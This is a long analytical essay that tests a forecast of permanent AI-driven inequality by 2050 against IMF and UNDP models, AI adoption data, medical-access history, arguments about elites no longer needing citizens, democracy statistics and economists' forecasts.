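Hunter-Torricke uses Chinese manufacturing as his example of a runaway lead, and his figure for electric vehicles is right. China made about 12.4 million electric cars in 2024, more than 70% of the world total, according to the International Energy Agency. His claim that China has overtaken the European Union as the largest car exporter can only be true if exports are measured by number of cars, because the EU's exports were still worth more in 2024.

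It is harder to show that automation produced this lead. China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, but its government also subsidised electric cars for over a decade, its battery makers built their own supply chains, and dozens of carmakers fought a price war at home. The "dark factories" he describes, which run with hardly any people, are not typical. BYD, the biggest Chinese maker of electric cars, had more than 900,000 employees at the end of 2024, over twice as many as Toyota, although many of them make batteries and phone parts.

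For poorer countries, the more worrying possibility is that robots will let Chinese firms keep their simplest factory work. That work was expected to move to lower-wage countries as Chinese wages rose, just as it had once moved to China. People in countries with no car industry would still gain from cheaper cars, but a car plant in Thailand or South Africa would face tougher competition.

### The IMF's model

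Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper subtitled *Mind the Gap*, simulated what AI might do to each region's GDP over ten years. They took earlier estimates of how much AI could raise productivity and rescaled them for each region:

regional gain = benchmark gain × (P × E) ÷ (benchmark P × benchmark E) × A

P is preparedness, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. E is exposure, measured as the share of workers in highly exposed occupations. A is access to chips, data and other AI technology, and it equals 1 when access is unrestricted.

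In services that countries mostly don't trade, such as health care and shops, the United States has a preparedness of 0.77 and an exposure of 0.67. For low-income countries, the figures are 0.35 and 0.47. Multiplying each pair gives 0.52 and 0.16, so even with the same access to AI, the productivity gain in low-income countries is about a third of the American gain.

Cerutti and colleagues fed these gains into the IMF's model of the world economy. Because nobody knows how much AI will raise productivity, they ran a high and a low case. The table shows how much higher GDP would be after ten years with AI than without it.

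| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia and Central Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Every region gains, and the richest gain most, but this widens the income gap only slightly relative to its current size. If the average American income were 40 times the average in a low-income country, the high case would raise that ratio to about 41.

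The economists also tried halving the productivity gains of emerging and low-income countries other than China, as might happen if export restrictions kept advanced chips from them. These countries' GDP gains fell by about one percentage point on average but remained positive. In another scenario, the economists raised each of these countries' preparedness to that of the best-prepared country in its group, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

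None of this rules out the collapse that Hunter-Torricke describes, because the model leaves out most of what would cause it. It has no unemployment or foreign ownership of firms, so it can't show displaced workers going without jobs or AI profits flowing abroad. It also treats administrative and support services as non-tradable. The international classification of industries includes call centres in that category, so the Philippines cannot lose its call-centre exports in this model. Software services are tradable, but the economists assume that customers do not easily switch between countries. The productivity gains are also modest, at 4.3% over ten years for the United States in the high case. AI that could replace most office workers would produce much larger gains, and probably larger losses too.

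Cerutti and colleagues cite a 2022 modelling study by Alonso and others in which better robots could reduce GDP in developing countries, especially if they replaced unskilled workers. In the model, robots save the most money where wages are high, so investment moves to rich countries, and the goods that poor countries make with cheap labour sell for less. This gives Hunter-Torricke's forecast better theoretical support than anything in his essay. However, it depends on robots doing unskilled manual work cheaply, and robots are much further from that than AI is from doing office work.

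### The UNDP's warning

Many lower-income countries have been catching up with richer ones for about fifty years. The UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could reverse this progress unless governments act. The title recalls the Great Divergence of the nineteenth century, when industrial countries pulled far ahead of the rest.

Schellekens, its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, describes two gaps. Rich countries have the skills and infrastructure to gain more from AI, and they have more money to protect people from its effects. Vietnam and the Philippines, for example, would have little money to retrain displaced clerks. The second gap matters for Hunter-Torricke's argument because a loss that a rich government could cushion might do lasting damage in a poor country.

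The UNDP makes no numerical forecast of divergence, but it is far more hopeful about growth than the IMF economists. It suggests AI could add around two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. Over ten years, that would raise GDP by about 22%, compared with 3% for emerging Asia in the IMF paper's high case. The two regions aren't identical, but the estimates differ so much that none of them deserves much confidence. If the UNDP's figure were right and poorer Asian countries got even half of that extra growth, they would be considerably richer than without AI, even if the gap between countries widened.

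### Who uses AI and who owns the computers

Microsoft uses anonymous data about its own products to estimate how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI, adjusting for differences in devices and internet access. The first two rows below come from its reports *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. The latest figures come from a Chinese news report published in September, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

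| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Microsoft and the press describe the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the North's rate has stayed between 1.7 and 1.8 times the South's. In the latest quarter, use grew by about 5.2% in the South and 4.7% in the North, so the South caught up very slightly in relative terms.

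Use is well below the averages in many low-income countries, where it is still close to 5%, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*. A count of users also gives the same weight to someone who asks a chatbot one question and a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Schellekens points to earlier research on why incomes diverged even though new technologies eventually reached almost every country. That research measured how intensively people used a technology as well as when it arrived. If intensity is included, the AI gap is probably wider than Microsoft's figures suggest.

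AI computing power is far more concentrated than AI use. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the data covered only a minority of the world's AI chips. The same year, Oxford University researchers found that only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres.

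How much AI a country uses is only loosely related to whether it owns the computers, however. In Microsoft's figures, the United States ranks only 21st in the world for AI use, at 33.0%, while Singapore reaches 64.3%. Singapore shows that a country can adopt AI widely while relying on models and chips that other countries design, although it is also rich and well connected.

This dependence will do less harm to a poor country that has alternatives. A sole supplier could demand minerals or trade concessions, as Hunter-Torricke fears. At present, American and Chinese companies compete for customers, and some publish open-weight models. Cerutti and colleagues found hope in DeepSeek, which built a strong open-weight model at much lower cost than its rivals. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, but a few countries control the supply of advanced chips to run it on. Schellekens adds that countries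 with weak regulators may come to rely on foreign systems they cannot check. Hunter-Torricke's forecast of dependence is better supported than his forecast of collapse, because much of that dependence already exists.

### Expert advice where experts are scarce

Poor countries have some protection in the short run because far fewer of their workers are in occupations highly exposed to AI. AI can't replace a farmer's labour in the field, but it could identify the pests eating her maize. In many villages, this would not take work from anyone because there is no agricultural adviser. AI could also fill gaps in clinics that have no specialist and in classes where one teacher has seventy pupils.

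Trials in Africa have produced some good results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians in Nairobi who worked with or without an AI tool that reviewed their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The share of patients who said they felt better afterwards did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The clinic company ran the study with OpenAI, which supplied the model.

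In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), De Simone and colleagues tested six weeks of after-school English lessons with an AI tutor in Nigeria. Pupils randomly selected for the lessons scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, which would move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. The other pupils had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours with a teacher in the room.

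In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to their revenue and profits. Owners who were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse, so access to the same tool widened the gap between them. All three studies used older models. Current ones would probably give better advice, but users would still have to judge which advice to follow and find the money to act on it.

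The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions as limits on what AI can do, and recommends cheap "small AI" that does one task in a local language. Kenya has used simple technology this way before. Its M-Pesa service let people send and save money by mobile phone without a bank account, and spread quickly in places without bank branches.

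Bill Gates wrote in an August essay, reported by Pringle (2026) for Fortune, that AI will be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented" or the worst source of injustice. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*, reported on 15 September that the Gates Foundation had urged technology companies and world leaders to act now, and had promised $1 billion over two years to widen access. About $400 million will go to education and another $400 million to health, including a tool that checks clinicians' reports for symptoms they may have missed. Farming and data collection in languages that current models handle badly will each get roughly $100 million. Gates acknowledged a "potential bias" because he still has financial ties to the technology industry.

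The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, called these sums a "tiny proportion" of what technology companies spend on their commercial products. The four American companies whose 2026 infrastructure plans Hunter-Torricke cites would together spend $1 billion about every 13 hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because adapting an existing model costs far less than building one. But $1 billion won't connect many villages to the electricity grid or replace the export income that a country like the Philippines could lose.

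## Whether the division would become permanent

Countries that fall behind can catch up. South Korea was among the poorest countries in the 1950s and is now rich. Hunter-Torricke rules out such a recovery for most people when he writes that by mid-century their prospects, healthcare and political power will have been "permanently curtailed". In his forecast, the elite has three advantages that might be hard to take away: longer lives, abilities augmented by AI, and a political system in which the majority no longer has much influence.

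Nobody could observe in 2050 that a division was permanent, so the claim has to rest on some mechanism that would stop later generations from undoing it. A very large gap in health or ability could still close within a few decades, as long as most people kept enough political power to demand their share. Losing that power would be harder to reverse, because people would need it to win back anything else.

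### Earlier forecasts of a divided species

In *The Time Machine* (1895), H. G. Wells imagined humanity splitting into two species. His traveller reaches the year 802,701 and finds the Eloi, who live idly above ground, and the Morlocks, who tend machines below it. He guesses that the Eloi descend from the rich and the Morlocks from their workers. Comfort has made the Eloi weak and stupid, and the Morlocks, on whose work they depend, eat them. Wells assumed that the classes would live apart for a very long time and that the rich would go on needing workers.

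The Princeton biologist Lee Silver imagined genetic engineering dividing humanity within a few centuries, much faster than natural evolution could. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), he described an America of 2350 in which a tenth of the population belongs to a "GenRich" class whose ancestors bought them better genes. The "Naturals" do low-paid service work, and eventually the two groups can no longer have children together. Silver assumed that genes for talent would be for sale, that most families could not afford them, and that governments would neither pay for them nor ban them. His division has a clearer reason to last than one based on access to AI, because children are born with the genes their ancestors bought but not with their parents' access to AI.

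The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari came closest to Hunter-Torricke's forecast in *Homo Deus*, first published in 2015. He warned of a "useless class" whom neither employers nor armies would need, living alongside an elite that upgrades itself with biotechnology. He thought twentieth-century governments had vaccinated and educated the masses partly because they wanted healthy workers and soldiers, and he assumed governments would lose this motive once machines did both jobs. Other writers have since developed that assumption into a detailed argument about AI and power.

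### How much longer the rich live

In the United States, the richest 1% of men already live 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1%, and the richest 1% of women live 10.1 years longer than the poorest 1%, according to a study described in the World Economic Forum's *How big is the lifespan gap between rich and poor* (2016). Over about 15 years, life expectancy rose by 2.34 years for men in the top 5% of earners and by 0.32 years for men in the bottom 5%. For women, it rose by 2.91 years in the top group and by about two weeks in the bottom group.

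The life expectancy gap between rich and poor has also grown in Sweden, which has a tax-funded health system, so American healthcare is probably not the only cause. In *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades*, Hagen, Laun and colleagues (2025) used official records of 9.4 million people aged 40 and over to estimate the difference in life expectancy at age 40 between the top and bottom of the income distribution.

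| Decade | Gap for men, in years | Gap for women, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 3.5 | No estimate |
| 1970s | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 1980s | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| 1990s | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 2000s | 9.4 | 6.9 |
| 2010s | 10.9 | 8.6 |

In Sweden, one of the world's most equal countries, incomes became more equal until about 1990, and social spending rose, yet the gap in life expectancy kept growing. If the men's gap continued to widen at the same rate, it would reach about 17 years in the 2050s, even without new technology.

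However, medical treatment contributed little to the widening. Hagen and colleagues compared deaths before age 75 that timely treatment could have avoided with those that prevention could have avoided. The richest and poorest quarters of the population gained almost equally from better treatment, but the richest gained far more from prevention. Smoking is probably part of the reason. In 1968, the poorest fifth of Swedish men were less likely to smoke than the richest fifth, but by 2017 their odds of smoking were 4.6 times as high.

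In Sweden, rich and poor shared the benefits of medical treatment more equally than any other part of progress, which fits poorly with Hunter-Torricke's expectation that "medical breakthroughs" will set the elite apart. Poor health can also cause low income, so money does not explain the whole gap in life expectancy. Life expectancy rose at every income level in every decade, so the poor lived longer than their parents even as they fell behind the rich.

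The gap between rich and poor does not have to keep growing, since some countries have narrowed it. *Global health 2050* reports that gaps narrowed in South Korea and many European countries but widened in the United States, Britain and Denmark. *The life expectancy gap* reports that the difference in men's life expectancy between Germany's richest and poorest areas grew from 5.7 years in 2003–2005 to 7.2 in 2020–2022.

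### Whether new medicines stay with the rich

HIV drugs are the best-known case of a life-saving treatment that began as a privilege. Combination therapy, introduced in 1996, made a fatal infection manageable, but it cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001, the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for $350 a year. International donors paid for treatment on a huge scale, and the standard pills now cost less than $45 a year. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, counted 31.6 million people on treatment at the end of 2024, more than three-quarters of those living with the virus.

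The price of the drugs fell by over 99%, and most of the people who benefited were poor. But the drugs came too late for more than ten million people who died in the decade after 1996. The recovery also required activists, generic manufacturers and foreign aid, which the United States began cutting in 2025. If rich countries lost all interest in the poor, as in the most pessimistic forecasts, the next such drug might spread more slowly.

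Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss, has spread with much less help from donors. The United States first approved it in 2017, and Novo Nordisk's patent in India expired in March 2026. At least six Indian companies launched copies the next day at 1,300 to 4,200 rupees a month, according to ThePrint's *Dr Reddy’s, Sun Pharma, Glenmark kick off generic semaglutide price war*. Starting doses of the two brands cost 8,800 and 10,850 rupees. Bloomberg Law's *Ozempic Copies at $14 in India as Novo Patent Expires* (2026) reported that the lowest price for a copy was about $14.

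*No longer just for the rich* (Mohan, 2026) reports that by June, GLP-1 injections were no longer reserved for wealthy Indians. *The GLP-1 Patent Split* (Jomard, 2026) contrasts markets like India with those where patents still keep copies out. In the United States, the main patent blocks copies until about 2032. Indians could therefore buy cheap copies roughly six years before Americans, the opposite of what one would expect if new medicines always reached rich countries first and stayed there.

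Fourteen dollars a month is still about 6% of the average Indian income, and patients may need the drug for life. South Africa got its first generic in August, but allAfrica's *The First Generic Weight Loss Drug Hit South Africa In August* (2026) questions whether prices will fall far enough to reach patients in public hospitals and clinics. In *Why generic obesity drugs are unlikely to help those who need them*, Verma (2026) expects drug companies to keep access difficult in poorer countries even as prices fall. In November, the Access to Medicine Foundation named access to insulin, alongside access to the new drugs, as a test of fairness. Insulin is cheap to make and doctors have used it since 1922, yet the World Health Organization estimates that about half the people who need it for type 2 diabetes do not get it.

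Treatments that hospitals have to prepare for each patient spread even more slowly. Casgevy, a gene-editing therapy for sickle-cell disease, had a US list price of $2.2 million when it was approved in 2023, and it requires chemotherapy and weeks in hospital. Most babies with the disease are born in sub-Saharan Africa. The breakthroughs Hunter-Torricke expects will probably reach most of the world within a few decades if they are pills. Treatments like Casgevy could remain limited to the rich for longer, though the automation he predicts should make laboratory and hospital work cheaper.

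In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) suggests that elites could permanently keep a treatment from everyone else by paying for their own research into ageing and genetic engineering and sharing the results only with each other, as a "club good". This seems unlikely while companies can earn far more by selling a drug to hundreds of millions of people, as Novo Nordisk did. It becomes more plausible if most people have no money to spend. Such secrets also tend to leak, especially when others can see that people in the group are still healthy at 110.

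Patents usually last 20 years. If a company patented a drug against ageing in 2035, the rich might well be its main users in 2050, and the world would look much as Hunter-Torricke predicts, but the patent would expire in 2055.

### What money buys in AI

The abilities that AI adds are available to more people than the word "elite" suggests. The main AI companies offer anyone with internet access limited free use of a capable model and charge for heavier use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, free users could send ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller model. Subscribers paying $200 a month had almost unlimited use and access to a version that used more computing power on each answer.

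Paid features have also become free quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 to ChatGPT subscribers at $20 a month in March 2023, and in May 2024 it gave free users limited access to GPT-4o, which was at least as good. That delay was 14 months, compared with nearly a decade for semaglutide in India. Competition from open-weight models adds to the pressure on companies to make paid features free.

A delay of about a year matters much more when people are competing with each other. An AI tutor from last year can still teach algebra well. But a trader using last year's model may lose money to one using this year's, and an older model may be a similar disadvantage in a lawsuit, an auction or an election campaign. In these contests, the rich could always be ahead even if everyone's tools kept improving.

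Wealthier people can also buy more of the same tool. Suppose a tenant spends $20 a month on AI and her landlord spends $20,000. Even if both use the same model at the same price, the landlord gets a thousand times as much work from it. In a dispute, he can have agents search every relevant court decision and draft a reply to every argument she might make. Phones are different, because owning a thousand is hardly better than owning one. The gap in how much AI people can use could grow much larger than the gap between free and paid models.

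Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, explain how the division might become permanent. Today, a talented person without money can join a company, start one or sell her skills to an investor, and new companies regularly displace established ones. If money could buy better work than any person can do, the investor would not need her. People who owned capital when AI overtook human workers would keep their advantage, and a person's status would depend on what their family had owned or done before then. Drago and Laine compare this to a feudal aristocracy.

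Individual fortunes could still shrink, since the rich would compete with one another and some would make bad decisions. But new members of the elite would mostly come from other rich families. That would be enough for Hunter-Torricke's forecast, which only requires the class to last, whichever families belong to it. Taxes and inheritance laws could break up the class, so whether it lasts depends on who controls the government.

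### Why rulers might stop needing the public

Drago and Laine, Carvalho, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make similar arguments that AI could cost most people their political power. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Governments look after ordinary people largely because they need their work, taxes and military service.
2. AI and robots will be able to supply the work, the revenue and the military force.
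3. Governments will then gain little from educating people, keeping them healthy or sharing power with them.
4. Votes and protests will be too weak to make up for this loss of bargaining power.
5. Once people have lost all these kinds of influence, they will have no means of regaining them.

Considerable historical evidence supports the idea that governments respond to citizens when they need them. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they relied more on their citizens for money and soldiers. Even dictatorships built schools because they needed skilled workers, and in South Korea and Taiwan this helped bring about democracy two generations later. Carvalho cites research by Acemoglu and Robinson in which European elites gave up wealth and power to prevent riots and strikes.

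Drago and Laine add an example from the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so only a small class of chariot-riding warriors could afford bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron then made it possible to arm large numbers of ordinary men, which spread power and reduced inequality. On this account, a later technology can disperse power that an earlier one concentrated for centuries.

But retired people have political power even though they do little paid work and no military service. Rich democracies spend around 8% of GDP on public pensions, and politicians are afraid to cut them because pensioners can vote and many younger people have parents they would rather not support alone. Pensioners arguably earned their claim by working, and today's workers pay for it, but they still show that a large group can keep its political power for decades after employers stop needing it.

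AI's ability to replace citizens would also vary by task. For revenue, Drago and Laine suggest that a warning sign would be taxes on AI companies approaching the share of government revenue that oil supplies in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (about 75%). Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. If taxes on AI companies approached the oil shares, governments would have much less financial reason to care whether their citizens prospered.

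Carvalho imagines rich families avoiding taxes by leaving the market. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, payroll and purchases. If it converted the factory to make robots, and the robots grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax. But a government could easily counter this by taxing the family's land and factory, which it can do without waiting for a sale.

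The military part of the argument is the most worrying. Soldiers and police have friends and relatives among the people they are supposed to control, and they sometimes refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated forces would remove this check, and that surveillance could identify organisers before a protest began. The evidence on surveillance is early, but research that Carvalho cites found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the purchases reduced it. Automated armies are further away, because they depend on robots as well as software.

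If governments no longer needed people, they might stop spending on them. For example, Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always prefer human teachers, a state that gains nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to pay teachers. Drago and Laine also fear that a country that supported its citizens would fall behind rivals that spent the money on AI. That pressure should weaken as economies grow, however. If keeping everyone at today's standard of living cost 30% of today's GDP, it would cost 3% of an economy ten times as large. A government could afford that with little sacrifice if someone could give it a reason to.

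The three works differ somewhat from Hunter-Torricke's forecast. Carvalho calls his scenario a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but disastrous outcome. He thinks cheap, widely available AI would limit the power of the leading companies but would not restore the elite's need for workers. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that people, including the rich, will hand over decisions to AI systems until nobody can take them back. For example, firms that kept human managers would lose to firms that replaced them with AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, both the majority and Hunter-Torricke's elite would lose power permanently.

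*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That progress depends on data centres, power stations and heavy investment, all of which angry voters or a political crisis could interrupt.

### The lesson of oil

Some governments already get much of their money without relying on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most sell oil. Drago and Laine named their "intelligence curse" after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to have worse governments and more poverty than expected. A ruler who can pay his army from oil revenue has less reason to build schools or seek consent for taxes.

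Oil money alone does not determine how a government treats its people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler from the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most of the population remained extremely poor.

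Drago and Laine take the comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. But Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolt much less of a threat, so a future ruler in Oman's position might behave like the one in Equatorial Guinea.

Norway is the main counterexample. It put its oil revenue into a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 per person, and it has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. But it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and a free press, long before it found oil. The order seems to matter, since a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering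 oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Established democracies would be in roughly the position Norway was in when it found oil, and they have a good chance of sharing AI's benefits. Many countries in the Global South would not be in that position. Still, Norway is an imperfect test of a world without work, because no country has yet had an economy that could function without its people. Most Norwegian adults have jobs, and most of the government's revenue comes from sources other than oil.

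The comparison with oil could also be too gloomy. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no evidence that resource wealth makes them more autocratic, so the curse itself is in dispute. Oil also harms economies in ways that AI might not, such as through large price swings. On the other hand, oil eventually runs out or loses its value, which gives rulers a reason to invest in their people, whereas AI would not run out.

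### Votes and taxes

People who lose their jobs can still vote. If AI put most people out of work in a democracy, they would be a majority with a strong common interest in taxing those who gained from AI. A party that promised to do so should win easily. Hunter-Torricke's forecast can therefore come true only if elections disappear or stop affecting what governments do.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how elections could continue but lose their effect. Politicians would rely on AI to advise them, write laws and explain existing ones, until neither politicians nor voters understood the decisions they were approving. Carvalho expects AI companies to influence governments through donations, the media and the growing share of tax revenue they provide. Other powerful industries have exerted similar pressures, which often distort policy but have rarely stopped a large, united majority for long.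 Voters also have more power now than they would later, because governments still need workers and soldiers.

People cannot vote in other countries' elections, which matters a great deal for a forecast about the "global majority". Filipinos who lost their jobs to Californian software could not vote in California. Their own government could try to tax the software company, but Carvalho notes that such a company can register its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its local subsidiary for using it, leaving little profit to tax. A lasting division between countries is therefore easier to imagine than one within a healthy democracy.

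Democracies have reduced great concentrations of wealth before. The richest 1% of people in Britain owned about 70% of private wealth before the First World War and around 20% by 1980. Inheritance taxes, whose top rate reached 80% after the Second World War, contributed to the fall. The top rate of income tax in the United States was above 90% for most of the 1950s. There would be good precedents for reversing the division if AI fortunes were the only obstacle.

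However, war was a major reason for those taxes. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied two centuries of taxation in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) and concluded that governments taxed the rich most heavily when they conscripted mass armies. People thought that if ordinary men had to risk their lives, the rich should at least contribute their money. The best precedent for taxing concentrated wealth therefore partly supports the view that citizens had influence because they were useful. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still came to tax the rich heavily, so military service cannot be the whole explanation.

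### How many people live in democracies

Hunter-Torricke writes that three-quarters of the world lived under democratic government in 2000 and that the figure is now "below half by many measures". The current figure is right, but the earlier one is much too high. Proto Thema, reporting an analysis by Our World in Data, puts the share in 2000 at 54%, the highest on record. The two figures for 2000 differ by about 1.3 billion people.

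The most recent figures come from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), an annual report by Sweden's V-Dem Institute based on assessments by thousands of experts.

| Share of the world's population living in | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 50% | 26% |
| Liberal democracies, which also have strong courts and civil liberties | 17% | 7% |
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 9% | 41% |

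The actual decline in the share of people living in democracies, from about half to about a quarter, is serious even without the exaggerated starting point, but it depends heavily on how India is classified. V-Dem's data count India, with more than 1.4 billion people, as an autocracy from 2017. India has also become less democratic in other datasets, but they still classify it as a democracy, according to Our World in Data's *Democracy*. Counting India as a democracy would raise the 2025 figure from 26% to about 44%. The number of democracies has fallen much less, from a peak of 95 in 2016 to 87, and Nord and colleagues say it could be anywhere from 74 to 95 because some countries are close to the dividing line.

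Much of the drop from 17% to 7% also comes from the United States, which lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, mainly because power became concentrated in the presidency. However, V-Dem's measures of US elections have so far remained stable. This matters for Hunter-Torricke's argument because voters in the country with the most AI wealth to tax can still remove their government.

AI did not cause most of this decline. V-Dem's measure of democracy for the average person peaked in 2003, and India's reclassification came five years before ChatGPT. But the figures show that people can lose political power while their governments still need their work and taxes, so the five-premise argument may be too optimistic about the present.

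Countries can also recover from a loss of democracy. Our World in Data notes that democracy declined in the 1930s and again in the 1960s and 1970s, and that people reversed the decline both times. According to Nord and colleagues, 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed, and ten of the 18 countries now democratising are recovering from a recent decline.

Democracy's recovery began in Portugal in 1974, when army officers overthrew a dictatorship and some of the troops sent to stop them refused to fire. A dictatorship with automated forces would depend on far fewer people, though the engineers who maintained those forces could still refuse to cooperate.

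## What economists and forecasters expect by 2050

Hunter-Torricke's forecast has a date but no numbers. Other forecasts published in 2026 include numbers, but most stop around 2030 and cover only the United States. In the one large survey that runs to 2050, economists expect the United States to become more unequal but the typical household to be richer than it is today.

### A survey that runs to 2050

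*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public on how AI would affect the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The questions took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

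The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all five-day jobs of this kind, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Everyone made a forecast for each scenario and an overall forecast that allowed for all three.

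The table shows the median forecasts for 2050.

| | Recent figure | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid AI | AI experts, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Wealth owned by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

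Even with rapid progress, the economists' forecast is far from "economic speciation". They expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939, and the median household to have 24% more income than in 2023. The superforecasters expected the distribution of wealth to change even less, with the richest tenth owning 75% in the same scenario.

Hunter-Torricke could still find some support in these figures. With rapid progress, the economy of 2050 would be 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast, but the median household's income would be only 7% higher. The AI experts expected faster growth than the economists, but a lower median income. The median forecasts come from separate questions and may not be exactly consistent, but they suggest that middle-income households would receive little of the gain from rapid progress.

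The economists were also very unsure what rapid progress would do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, gives their 80% range for labour-force participation in that scenario as 45.5% to 61%. Karger and colleagues pooled the individual forecasts and found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of Americans had left the workforce.

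Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and it displayed historical data prominently, which may have biased their answers towards past trends. It covers only the United States, so its results can't be applied to the Global South, where most of Hunter-Torricke's "global majority" lives.

AI has also improved quickly since the survey closed. The best agent scored 41.3% on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which suggests that AI is already close to the slow scenario's standard for 2030. Economists asked today would probably put the probability of slow progress well below 39%. Their economic forecasts might not change much, though, since a separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts.

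### Anthropic's three futures for 2030

In September 2026, economists working with Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models what AI might do to the American economy by 2030. They set out three scenarios and declined to give any of them a probability. The first four rows of the table are their assumptions, and the rest are results.

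| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can do or help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use it for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
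| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of work that AI affects: 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the scenario. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people adopted it as slowly as in the modest one, it would affect 10% of work, less than in the substantial scenario. Korinek says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI will have no economic impact if it can do amazing things "but nobody uses it".

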